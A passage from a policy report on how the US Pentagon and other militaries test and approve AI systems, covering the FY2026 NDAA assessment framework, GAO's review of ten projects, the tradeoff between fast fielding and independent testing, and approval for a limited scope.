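Congress had already begun to set its own rules in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, three weeks before the AI strategy. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* explains that section 1533 requires a team from across the department to write a framework for assessing AI models. The framework must include performance standards, test procedures, security requirements and compliance with the department's ethical principles.

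AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*, a less authoritative source, gives deadlines of June 2026 for creating the team and June 2027 for the framework. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")*, the department must assess major AI systems by 2028 and the team ends by 2030. Courtney's *The AI Acquisition Nexus* says programme managers face the act's demands and the 30-day target for new models at the same time. The department could bring in more than a dozen monthly updates before the framework is due.

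According to Lawfare, section 1061 of the act also gives Congress more oversight of autonomous weapons, including the department's legal analysis, and section 6603 directs the intelligence agencies to set risk-based testing standards for common uses of AI. These standards could cover the escalation adviser if an intelligence agency ran it.

The chief AI office leads the section 1533 team. It is also responsible for getting new models into use within 30 days, and since August 2025 it has reported to the under secretary who runs the Barrier Removal Board. Its staff may assess models fairly, but they aren't independent of the effort to adopt them.

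Some of the tools for these assessments may come from Mystic Depot, the department's March 2026 call for evaluation software and benchmarks. The journalist Michael Peck reported that the software should compare people alone, AI alone and the two together, which is an uplift study with an added AI-only group. It should also simulate network failures and run automated attacks on the AI. ExecutiveGov adds that the benchmarks must resist gaming, work with material classified up to top secret, and use open models as a comparison to show what counts as a good score.

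A benchmark like this would be useful for the drone recogniser and for many office tasks. A benchmark for nuclear advice would require someone to decide which answers are good, which is the problem Jensen and colleagues faced.

### GAO's review of ten projects

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, examines how military AI projects follow the Pentagon's guidelines. The Pentagon had reported 378 uses of AI by February, and GAO surveyed officials about ten of them, including automatic target recognition and AI agents. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* reports that most of the ten projects had taken at least initial steps to apply the Pentagon's six tenets of "Responsible AI", which cover topics such as oversight, testing and trust.

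*The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an NPR report from KJZZ, gives the less reassuring answers. Six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in using the system in an operational environment, four said the project's requirements weren't aligned with the tenets, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment.

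The first of these figures is not necessarily bad news, because a team that looks for risks should find some. The third is more worrying, since changes after fielding can make earlier tests irrelevant. But some projects were at an early stage, and a team that answered "don't know" may still have a plan for monitoring. GAO also didn't choose the ten projects at random, so we can't conclude that 30 percent of the other 368 have no such plan. The survey covered guidelines, not whether any of the ten systems worked, and GAO's Alissa Czyz pointed out that the guidelines come from a memo rather than a binding instruction.

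Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports GAO's finding that the division responsible for the tenets had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026. The department hadn't completed 29 of its 64 planned efforts by April. A council where officials shared problems didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and four parts of the department told GAO that more collaboration could have eased difficulties they had during the gap. The Pentagon agreed to give the council a charter and address the division's staffing, but a GAO representative told NPR that it had done neither by 22 October.

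In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) followed a hypothetical AI programme through the Pentagon's planning steps for buying software and found a related weakness in the written guidance. The rules supported AI testing and frequent releases, but the main planning documents contained little guidance on when to retrain a model or how to manage a decline in its performance. Some of the missing advice is in supplementary documents, but a programme office with no specialist to consult may not find it.

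### Britain, NATO and China

Britain has no close equivalent of the US test director's office. Its Ministry of Defence relies heavily on safety cases, a type of assurance case. The ministry's 2024 directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, requires the main defence organisations to appoint senior officers responsible for AI and calls for closer scrutiny of riskier uses.

British experience also shows how a safety case can fail. In September 2006 a Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The company BAE Systems had led work on its safety case. Another company, QinetiQ, had acted as independent adviser but hadn't challenged the argument hard enough. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found the case riddled with errors. Many of those involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. The ministry created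 a separate regulator for military aviation in 2010.

NATO leaves the testing of national weapons to its members. Its AI strategy, revised in 2024, calls for an alliance-wide network to test and validate AI. NATO also buys some systems itself, and completed its purchase of a version of Maven in March 2025, about six months after setting out what it needed. An ally could save a lot of money by accepting another member's tests, but would have to check that they covered its terrain, data and operators. A recogniser that an American unit had tested in the desert would need more test flights before a Norwegian unit relied on it.

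In February 2022, China's armed forces adopted new rules that cover performance tests, operational tests and assessments after equipment enters service. On paper, this sequence looks fairly similar to American practice. But China publishes almost no results, and outsiders can't tell how strictly its forces apply the rules to AI. Chinese researchers do publish claims about speed. Reuters reported in October 2025 that a team at Xi'an Technological University said its planning system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, work that would take human planners 48 hours. As with the US Air Force's DASH experiments, the speed figure doesn't measure how many assessments were right.

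### The case for speed

Supporters of faster fielding can point out that an army waiting for test results keeps using its old system, which may be worse than the new one. Hegseth wrote in the January strategy that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", and simple arithmetic supports this claim for some systems.

Suppose an army's current recogniser finds 70 of every 100 launchers, a new one should find 85, and 100 launchers pass the army's drones each month. During six months of testing, the army would miss 90 launchers that the new software would have found. Now suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the new software has a hidden fault and finds only 20 in 100. If crews notice within a month and switch back, the expected loss from fielding it immediately is 5 launchers (0.1 × 50). Even if the fault went unnoticed for six months, the expected loss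 would be 30, still fewer than 90.

Fast fielding also produces evidence. Real crews and a real enemy reveal problems that testers miss, and the department aims to collect feedback from users within days. If testing takes too long, the developer may have replaced the model by the time the report is finished. The F-35's simulator was ready only after the programme had built more than 900 aircraft. Even critics accept part of this argument. War on the Rocks calls the removal of old barriers necessary and overdue, but complains that the department hasn't built enough capacity to evaluate what it now buys. On 1 May 2026, for instance, the department went from one approved supplier of frontier AI models on its most secret networks to eight, without a matching increase in evaluation staff.

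However, the launcher example leaves out false marks and the people killed because of them. It also assumes that crews can recognise the fault, which is plausible for a drone that flies past launchers every day. But the escalation adviser could overestimate the risk of war for years without anyone knowing, and a government that acted on a bad estimate once might not get the chance to switch back.

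### The case for independent testing

People who build or buy a system have an interest in believing it works, and they often control the evidence. The US Army's early claims for Patriot were far too high, and it took outside auditors and physicists to show how little evidence supported them. This can happen without anyone lying, because a programme manager who has promised a system by June will tend to see a failed flight as bad luck and a successful one as typical. An independent tester can insist on the winter flights, keep the hidden sites secret, and report failures to someone who can stop the programme.

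Independence becomes more important as systems spread. The goal of the January strategy is to give three million military and civilian staff access to leading AI models. A fault in one model would affect all its users at once, much as a single error in shared software may have stopped a dozen drone boats. If a small test team finds the fault first, users don't each have to discover it themselves.

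Poor testing can also slow adoption. War on the Rocks argues that operators will learn to distrust and work around a model if nobody has mapped how it fails. The special operators in Somalia who disconnected Maven did that. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's CSET told Military Times that responsible AI "should be considered the same as operationally effective AI", because both require people to know what a system can and can't do.

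Removing test requirements does not guarantee speed either. The strategy called for first demonstrations of its seven leading projects within six months. The department missed that deadline, according to War on the Rocks, and had said nothing about the projects' status by August, although it had launched Agent Network in June. Testing may therefore not have been the main obstacle.

Testing can be faster without giving up independence. CNAS recommends putting operators alongside developers early, when mistakes are cheapest to fix. It also suggests changing safety rules written for crewed aircraft, since a drone crash on an empty range puts fewer lives at risk. Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, several of whom worked in the Pentagon's AI office, propose in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) agreeing at the start on what a programme must show and who must approve it. They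 expect clear, consistent requirements to save time because developers would no longer have to guess what evidence each reviewer wants. They haven't shown how much time this saves in practice, but discovering in the final month that a drone still needs testing in snow would delay a programme.

### Fielding for a limited use

Kapusta and colleagues define assurance as grounds for sufficient confidence that a system will achieve its aims "within its defined scope" without unacceptable risk. They accept that some risk always remains, and they make approval depend on continued checks after fielding. Officials can therefore approve a system for a narrow scope first and widen it as evidence arrives.

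The recogniser's first approval might cover reconnaissance platoons in daylight on open ground, where crews found 29 of 30 launchers. An analyst would check every mark before the battery fired, and the platoons would keep the old software so they could switch back. Range staff would keep testing at dusk under netting, and the army would extend the approval if the results improved. An independent office could review the flight logs every few months without delaying the first drones.

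The escalation adviser could start by suggesting which reports an analyst should reread. A wrong suggestion would waste half an hour of the analyst's time. After a year of scored forecasts, the staff might let it estimate how soon a rival's forces could be ready to move. Ministers' briefings could still exclude its estimate of whether the rival's leaders would order a nuclear strike, because another year without a nuclear crisis would give the staff no new outcome to score that estimate against.
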